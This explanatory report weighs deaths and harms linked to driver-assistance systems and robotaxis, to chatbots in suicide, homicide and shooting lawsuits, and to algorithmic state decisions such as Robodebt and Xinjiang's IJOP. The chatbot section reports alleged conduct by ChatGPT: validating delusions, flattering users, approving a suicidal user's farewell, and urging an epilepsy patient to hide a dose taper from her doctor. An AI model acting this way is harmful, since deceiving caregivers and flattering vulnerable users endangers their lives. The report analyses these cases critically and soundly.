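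Nobody has a reliable crash rate for Autopilot, so it is unclear how these deaths compare with deaths in ordinary driving. Tesla receives automatic crash data mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

In August 2026, a Tesla crossed a grass median in New Jersey and hit an oncoming car, killing its driver. Tesla confirmed that Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was active within 30 seconds of the collision, but the driver may have taken over before the car left its lane, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* (2026). On 30 September, a passenger died in Naples, Florida, when a Tesla left the road and struck a traffic-light pole. Tesla again confirmed that one of the systems was active, but UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* (2026)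 reports that the police had not determined the cause.

In two other cases, the evidence comes from the drivers, who may have had a reason to blame the car. *Une Tesla en mode Full Self-Driving tue un piéton de 71 ans* (2026) describes the deaths of a 76-year-old woman, killed when a Tesla crashed into a house near Katy, Texas, and a pedestrian on a California freeway. In all four cases, the link to the automated system is alleged.

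### Tesla in court

In August 2025 a Miami jury awarded $329 million over a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot hit a parked car and its owners, killing a woman and injuring a second person. The jury assigned Tesla $243 million of this, made up of a third of the $129 million in compensation and all of the $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported in November that Tesla had appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect.

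Tesla has settled other cases before trial. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. Earlier that summer it settled a suit over the fatal crash that led to a federal defect investigation of its automated-driving system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Settlements don't establish whether the system was at fault, so the Miami case remains the main test of how a jury divides responsibility between driver and system.

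The deadliest single crash linked to a learned driving system was probably in China. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. Xiaomi said its driver-assistance system had been driving at 116 km/h and warned of an obstacle seconds before the collision, and that the driver then took control. This account shows that the system was in use shortly before the crash, but not that it caused the deaths.

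### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's software caused the dragging because it misclassified the collision and failed to detect that she was under the car.

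California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, after regulators accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs by far the largest driverless service in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving its cars. One person died in a San Francisco collision involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. A motorcyclist died in Arizona in 2025 after hitting a Waymo, and a pedestrian died in a Dallas crash in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, so on current evidence these deaths belong in a count of crashes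 involving driverless cars but not in a count of deaths caused by the driving system.

### Driverless cars and human drivers, per mile

The number of deaths in automated cars means little without the distance driven. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles and divides crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier comparison by the same group covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries.

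Waymo applies the same approach to newer data on its safety page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. These are its rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

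The gain varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. The driving system can avoid turning across oncoming traffic at the wrong moment, but it has less control over the driver behind it. Crash reports from Los Angeles County fit this explanation. The Waymo was stationary in 82 of the 186 crashes reported there in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times.

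One objection is that the human benchmark covers only surface streets in the cities where Waymo operates. Waymo adjusts the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, which matters because the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. The results don't show how the cars would perform on freeways, in snow or in the countryside. Waymo began freeway rides only in late 2025 and has stopped them twice.

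The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment, so a careful driver in a new car would be a harder comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving newer cars with modern driver assistance. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the gap, though the study could not isolate sober and attentive drivers.

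Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The figure for serious crashes depends on very few events. Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, a reduction of 55 crashes, or 95%. Waymo leaves a case out of this category until it obtains the police report, so a few late reports could change the percentage noticeably. Waymo itself publishes the comparison, but other researchers can check the federal crash data it uses.

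Deaths are rarer still. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human fatality rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so roughly three or four deaths would be expected if people had driven Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Three people have died in crashes involving Waymo. Because that count is so small, the expected number over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so driverless cars could be about five times safer than human drivers or more than twice as dangerous.

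Waymo was at fault in none of the deaths, but a fair comparison using only at-fault deaths would also exclude those that human drivers did not cause. The national rate also includes deaths on freeways and rural roads. Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to support the claim that they injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate, but not yet enough to establish how many lives they save.

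### How deaths can rise while driving gets safer

Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. Its crash rate per mile fell over the same period, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Annual deaths can also rise while the death rate falls. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year with 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so about one person dies. Later it drives 10 billion miles a year at a rate of 0.3. The rate has fallen by three-quarters, but annual deaths have risen to 30. Human drivers at the original rate would have killed 120 people over that distance.

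Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and at the 2022 rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, about 43,000 people die. If driverless cars drove all those miles at a tenth of that rate, they would be involved in about 4,300 deaths a year. Road deaths would fall by about 38,600 a year, but the remaining deaths would still be more than 12 times the toll of the two 737 MAX crashes combined.

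Incident counts can mislead in the same way. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with miles driven in California. The monthly count rose slightly while the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant. The rate is approximate because the mileage covered only California, while the incidents came from several places.

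### One car and a whole fleet

A car crash usually kills a handful of people at most, because only those in the vehicles and anyone they hit are at risk. The Lion Air crash killed all 189 people on board. A single car cannot do comparable damage, however badly its software fails, unless the crash involves a bus, a crowd or dangerous cargo.

A fleet that runs the same software can repeat one mistake in many places. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles. It updated the software and returned to freeways in July. Then three of its cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic.

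On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all its US markets, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reported. The construction-zone incidents that led to the order caused no injuries or collisions, but they show that the first repair did not fix the fault.

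A software update also failed to keep Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. The company finished updating its whole fleet in November 2025, but most of the incidents that NHTSA later examined happened after that date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). One update can correct thousands of cars much faster than any campaign could retrain as many drivers, but if the update is wrong, all of those cars keep the fault.

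The number of people a fault could kill grows with the size of the fleet. A fault that killed one person for every 10,000 cars would kill about 200 people across the 2 million Teslas in the Autopilot recall, more than died in either 737 MAX crash. The same fault in Waymo's fleet of 3,871 cars would probably kill nobody.

The harm a fault causes also depends on how quickly it appears. The 737 MAX's fault caused two crashes more than four months apart, and grounding the aircraft after the second prevented a third. Regulators could have grounded it after the first, but they relied on instructions to pilots instead. A faulty update that affected thousands of moving cars at once would leave much less time to intervene. None of the road deaths described here resulted from such an update.

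## How many deaths have been linked to chatbots, and what did the chatbots contribute?

In the best-documented cases, relatives, survivors or public authorities blame a chatbot at least partly for 22 deaths. Eight of those people died in one attack, the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. By early December 2026 no court had decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths, so every link is still an allegation, though the evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others. The total number of claims is larger, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, though some of these suits concern people who survived.

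### Suicides and a killing, 2023 to 2025

In the earliest widely reported case, a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide in 2023 after talking for about six weeks with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. He had become intensely anxious about climate change. His widow showed the messages to the newspaper *La Libre* and said he would still be alive without the conversations. The messages are good evidence that the conversations took place, but the claim that he would otherwise have lived rests on her judgement.

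Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother sued that October. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company over this kind of product. In May 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google and Character.AI's two founders, according to Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents the family. Judges assume at that stage that the allegations are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the allegations will not be tested at trial.

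Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, using his chat logs to argue that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI has also told the court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The two accounts could both be true, since ChatGPT could have referred him to a helpline in some replies and made things worse in others.

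San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raine case with 11 others in February. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that eight of the 12 were in the lawyers' original petition, and that five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court. The judge there allowed both suits to continue because whether ChatGPT caused the killing is a different question from whether it caused the suicide (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull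 plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

### The shootings in Florida and Tumbler Ridge

Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT failed to detect signs of a threat in its conversations with the accused gunman.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and she kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised that the company had not reported her.

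The main factual dispute is over what OpenAI's staff knew. The plaintiffs allege that employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the police, and that company leaders overruled them. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a report. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes that threshold as a "credible and imminent" threat.

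OpenAI has also told the court that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). These figures make it less likely that ChatGPT helped plan an attack on that school, but they don't help much in judging whether earlier conversations encouraged her interest in violence, as British Columbia's government alleges. OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed, so outsiders cannot yet check either claim.

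### Two deaths in 2026

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died on about 12 February 2026. She had learned that she would lose her job and worried that her seizure medicine was affecting her speech in interviews. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that she asked ChatGPT in January about reducing the dose. Her parents allege that it produced a day-by-day schedule that reduced the dose to zero in about 25 days. As the dose fell, she described confusion, lost time and symptoms like her earlier seizures. The New York Times reviewed her messages and found that she had expressed concern at least 158 times.

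The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, a test found the drug in her body at about a fifth of the lowest usual therapeutic level.

Of these cases, Wan's has the clearest physical path from a chatbot's advice to a death. Stopping an effective medicine makes seizures more likely, and uncontrolled seizures make this kind of death more likely. Roughly 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy die this way each year, including some who take their medicine, so she might have died anyway. But she died about two days after her last dose, when symptoms had already returned. Her neurologist told the Times he would not have considered taking her off the drug. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older model, GPT-4o, which the company removed from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February.

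Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. His parents say he had no history of mental illness and that, 23 days before his death, he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they also say police investigators found that his long exposure to these conversations contributed to his death. Such an official finding would be unusual among these cases, but so far the only account of it comes from the family.

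### Where the lawsuits stand

| Case | Deaths | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | 1 | Companies agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Adam Raine and the four other deaths in the original petition | 5 | Undecided in San Francisco state court |
| Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg | 2 | Undecided, with separate state and federal suits |
| Florida State University | 2 | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the amended suits |
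| Tumbler Ridge | 8 | 41 federal suits, with a hearing due on 17 December |
| Bowen Wan | 1 | Filed in October and added to the San Francisco cases |
| Mathias Habib | 1 | Filed in October and expected to join the San Francisco cases |

These cases account for 20 deaths. Adding the Belgian man and a woman whose mother has sued OpenAI (a case described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*) brings the total to 22. Counting the Tumbler Ridge attacker would make it 23.

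The courts may resolve many of these suits without deciding what caused the deaths. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argues that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. A product's maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even without negligence, but that rule may not apply to services. The December hearing will consider whether the cases should be heard in British Columbia instead. OpenAI could win on any of these points even if ChatGPT contributed to the attack.

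Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight new suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state could probably prove that charge without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

### What the chatbots allegedly did

Many of the complaints describe long relationships with a chatbot. According to Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the whole exchange in Setzer's case could end in harm without any single message being unsafe. Safety tests that grade one reply at a time would therefore miss the problem. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Wan's record with ChatGPT contained more than 270,000 messages, according to Realtid's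 *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*. However, length alone is weak evidence that a chatbot caused harm, because loneliness or illness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more.

The plaintiffs also blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. If a man tells a friend that his mother is plotting against him, the friend will usually express some doubt. A chatbot that agrees with him instead, at any hour and with a memory of everything he has said, seems to confirm the belief. This argument is the core of the Adams family's case. But people with delusions also find confirmation in television programmes and chance remarks, so Soelberg's delusions might have become just as dangerous without ChatGPT.

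Discouraging someone from seeking help has a more direct effect, because it can keep away a person who would have intervened. Wan's parents allege that before a medical appointment ChatGPT urged her not to mention the plan, and that it praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. A doctor who knew about the plan would very likely have tried to stop it. ChatGPT answered the final messages of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, with an approving farewell, quoted in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). He may already have decided to end his life by then, so the reply is better evidence that a safeguard failed than that ChatGPT caused his death.

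Failure to escalate is a different kind of contribution, because it doesn't require the chatbot to have made anyone worse. Its role in a death depends on whether a warning would have saved lives. British Columbia claims in its complaint that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. But Canadian police had already visited the attacker's home over concerns about her mental health. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to act, or they might still have failed to prevent the attack.

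Other developers do report some users. In September 2026 a woman in the United States told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she was ready to attack a sheriff's office, and later that she had bought a gun. An employee passed the messages to police, who arrested her within days, according to Vedomosti's *ChatGPT убил девушку*. Such reports can bring a quick police response, but nobody can know whether she would have carried out the threat.

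### OpenAI's estimate and the base rate

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. At 1.2 billion users, the same share would be 1.8 million, and alerting the emergency services about every such user would produce an unmanageable number of reports. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are rare and hard to measure. The figure also doesn't measure how many of these people were suicidal before they opened the chatbot.

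The number of users who die by suicide would be large even if chatbots had no effect. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If 1.2 billion users died at that rate, the number of deaths each year would be:

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000

That is nearly 300 a day. The yearly total would be 97,200 if chatbots prevented a tenth of these deaths and 118,800 if they raised the rate by a tenth. Even in the first case, some families would find distressing conversations on the dead users' phones, so a few dozen lawsuits are compatible with either. People whom a chatbot helped through a crisis mostly go uncounted, because a prevented death doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

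Real users differ from the world's population in age, income and country, and any of these differences could move the expected number well above or below 108,000. The argument holds as long as the expected number is far larger than the count of known cases, which it is at any plausible rate.

Even conversations about suicide shortly before a death can be a coincidence in this sense. If one in ten of those 108,000 people mentioned their suicidal thoughts to a chatbot in their last weeks, there would be 10,800 such records a year even if the chatbots had no effect.

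Because of the base rate, a count of deaths doesn't show whether chatbots contributed, but the details of a single case can still provide evidence. If a chatbot told someone to hide a dangerous plan from her doctor, that is evidence that it contributed to her death, however many other users died that year. The base rate also gives no reason to assume that the effect is small. A 1% increase in deaths would mean about 1,080 more a year, three times the toll of the two 737 MAX crashes, and a count of lawsuits would not reveal it.

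### Studies of harm and benefit

The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Because assignment was random, the chatbot probably caused most of the difference, although people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, which can exaggerate a treatment's measured effect. The researchers monitored the conversations for safety, a protection that ordinary ChatGPT users lack. The trial was far too small to detect an effect on suicide.

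For general-purpose chatbots, the evidence is more mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The participants who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether having one is better than having none.

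McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had ranked the questions by risk. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest risk group, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on the medium-risk questions. The results are weak evidence of how current models behave in long conversations, because single questions are the easiest test for a safeguard and the models tested are now more than a year old.

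Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose chatbot use had possibly harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. The real number of patients harmed could be much higher, because clinicians record chatbot use only if it comes up. It could also be lower, because some patients' delusions may have been worsening for other reasons when they talked about them to a chatbot.

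Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. These incidents show the variety of harms but not their rate, and because they come from reports of harm, they can't show how many children chatbots helped. Together, these studies support the limited conclusions that a supervised therapy chatbot can relieve symptoms over a few weeks and that some vulnerable people appear to get worse during heavy use of general chatbots. None of the studies measures how the benefits compare with the harms.

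### How to measure the net effect

The cleanest study would recruit people who don't yet use a chatbot, offer access to a random half, and compare later deaths in the two groups. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise from a rate of 9 deaths per 100,000, it would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year, and even more if many people ignored the offer.

Suicide attempts are perhaps 20 times as common as suicide deaths, so a trial that counted attempts would need only about 900,000 people in each group. That is a small share of ChatGPT's users but far more people than an ordinary clinical trial enrolls. The effect on attempts might also differ from the effect on deaths.

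OpenAI could run a more practical version within ChatGPT by randomly giving users different safeguards, such as earlier referral to a human counsellor or a limit on very long conversations. Independent researchers could then link consenting users to hospital and death records. Because this would compare versions of ChatGPT with each other, it would show which design choices save lives, but not whether any version is better than no chatbot.

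The withdrawal of GPT-4o in February 2026 allows a cheaper test. Researchers with access to usage data could compare emergency visits before and after that date among heavy users of GPT-4o and similar users of other models. If GPT-4o was harmful, visits should have fallen more among its users. But some users were strongly attached to it, and losing it may have caused distress, so the comparison would need to run for months after the withdrawal.

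## How large are the harms where a state or a platform acted on an algorithm's output?

Chinese authorities held up to a million people in camps in Xinjiang during a campaign that relied partly on a police data platform. In Myanmar, the army killed an estimated 10,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, in 2017, after hatred of them had spread on Facebook for years. Either harm is far larger than that of the two 737 MAX crashes if all of it is attributed to the system involved. But people chose the policies and gave the orders, and in most of these cases nobody knows how much harm they would have done without the system.

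The table gives the total harm in each case, whatever part the system played.

| Case | People harmed | Kind of system | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 26,000 parents wrongly treated as frauds | Learned | Contributory |
| Robodebt, Australia | 433,000 to over 500,000 people | Rule-based | Direct |
| Xinjiang | Up to 1 million in camps | Mostly rule-based | Contributory |
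| Facebook in Myanmar | About 10,000 deaths and 725,000 refugees | Learned | Alleged |
| Lavender, Gaza | Unknown | Learned | Alleged |
| Kargu-2 drone, Libya | No confirmed deaths | Learned | Alleged |
| School in Minab, Iran | About 156 to 175 deaths | Learned, with a general-purpose model | Alleged |
| Chinese ship | None (near miss) | General-purpose model | Alleged |

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

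In 2013, the Dutch tax authority introduced a risk classification model that scored applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked without a programmer writing each change. Nationality affected the score, and the officials received no explanation of why a score was high.

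A high score led only to a check, and most of the damage came from what officials did next. They could stop payments while they investigated. A parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of her own contribution, might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Officials also marked many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which denied them an ordinary repayment plan. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach to repayment until 2019.

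*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) estimates that the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated 26,000 childcare benefit recipients as deliberate fraudsters. The compensation scheme, which uses broader criteria, had recognised more than 40,000 affected parents by 2025.

Amnesty blamed the discriminatory model for much of the harm. *Blind voor mens en recht*, the Tweede Kamer's 2024 parliamentary inquiry report, concludes first that bad choices in making and applying the law laid the basis for much of the misery. Its second conclusion is that officials treated people who had made small mistakes as frauds. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the inquiry also found that the government had acted illegally and that members of parliament and the press had created hype about fraud.

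Some families would have lost their benefits even without the model. In one set of investigations, officials picked childminding agencies that they suspected of fraud and stopped payments to the agencies' clients as a group, regardless of the parents' scores. The model is best graded as a contributory cause, because it helped choose whom officials checked but didn't set the penalties.

Well over a thousand children of affected parents went into care, but it is hard to tell how many of these placements the scandal caused. Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones in 2022 and found no sign that the scandal had made child-protection measures more likely on average. Debt may still have been decisive for some of the affected families, since an average can conceal individual cases.

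### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much simpler. Welfare payments depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office records income over longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme's software divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her pay over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. She therefore appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she had no income, and the software calculates that she was overpaid. The government treated such results as debts unless people could find old payslips to disprove them. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's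 financial regulator. Some people therefore needed records that were many years old.

In *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee estimated that the Robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims, which may include people whom the scheme affected in other ways.

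A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the commissioner called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the law, but ministers and officials went ahead. Despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

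The averaging rule directly produced the false debts, and nobody now seriously defends the calculation. Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister, rejected the commission's findings against him, but that dispute is about what ministers knew.

The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts, and the commissioner was confident there had been other such deaths. The causal link is weaker for the deaths than for the debts, because a suicide usually has several causes. Neither country has a reliable count of deaths.

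### Mass detention in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a database and alert system that police use to monitor residents of Xinjiang, in western China. Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the mobile app that officials use to connect to it, and worked out what data the app collects and what instructions it sends them.

IJOP combines information such as people's blood type, electricity use and parcel deliveries, Human Rights Watch researcher Maya Wang said in an interview that the organization published. It sends an alert if a person's profile matches any of 36 "person types" that officials have chosen for closer observation, the South China Morning Post reported. Much of the logic is simple. For example, one rule calls for an investigation if the driver of a car is not its registered owner. Other parts of the surveillance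 network, such as face recognition at checkpoints, use machine learning, but the alerts that Human Rights Watch could examine mostly followed written rules.

Police then decided what to do about each alert. The best evidence of their decisions comes from the China Cables, leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. One covers a week in June 2017, when IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

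About two-thirds of the people flagged that week lost their freedom. At that pace, officials would have sent about 815,000 people to the camps in a year, which makes the usual estimate of up to a million plausible. But a single week near the height of the campaign is a poor basis for an annual figure, and the million is an outside estimate that nobody has been able to check inside the camps.

China's embassy in London called the documents a fabrication. The Chinese government has defended the surveillance as necessary to prevent terrorism and help the region's economy grow, the Taipei Times (2019) reported. The government describes the camps as vocational training centres. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that large-scale arbitrary detention had taken place, at least between 2017 and 2019.

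If the documents are genuine, IJOP contributed to the detentions. The government had already decided on mass internment, and it had informants, home visits and older police lists to draw on. Without IJOP, officials would probably have detained many people anyway, but more slowly, and they might have chosen different people.

IJOP played a larger role in a second harm. Human Rights Watch estimates that the wider campaign subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression, including checkpoint networks that restrict their movement. Police could hardly check identities on that scale, against up-to-date records, without some kind of computer system.

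### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began killing Rohingya civilians and burning their villages in the country's west. A UN fact-finding mission reported a year later that about 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh and that an estimate of 10,000 deaths was conservative. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières had estimated from surveys of refugees that at least 6,700 people died violently in the first month. The scale of the killing is therefore fairly well established, although Myanmar's government rejected the mission's findings.

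For years beforehand, nationalist monks, politicians and the army had used Facebook to describe the Rohingya as invaders and animals. The UN mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, in a country where most users thought of it as the internet. It also called the company's response slow and ineffective. But the mission did not measure how much violence the posts had caused, and it called for an independent study to find out.

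Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a consultancy, and published it in November 2018. The company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence. BSR mainly examined Facebook's content rules, its moderation and conditions in Myanmar, and did not estimate how much the ranking system had contributed.

A platform can do harm just by carrying posts, and its ranking system may add to that harm by affecting which posts people see. Facebook's system predicted how likely each user was to react to a post, comment on it or share it, and put the posts with the highest predicted engagement near the top of the feed. Posts that make people angry often attract many reactions, so the system could have spread them further than users would have by themselves.

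In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International argued that this happened, and that the company, now called Meta, "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. Its evidence included interviews with Rohingya refugees and internal company documents. According to one document from 2020, more than 70% of the views of a video of an anti-Rohingya monk came from Facebook's automatic suggestions. That is good evidence of amplification, but only for one video, three years after the killings. Several other documents concern different countries.

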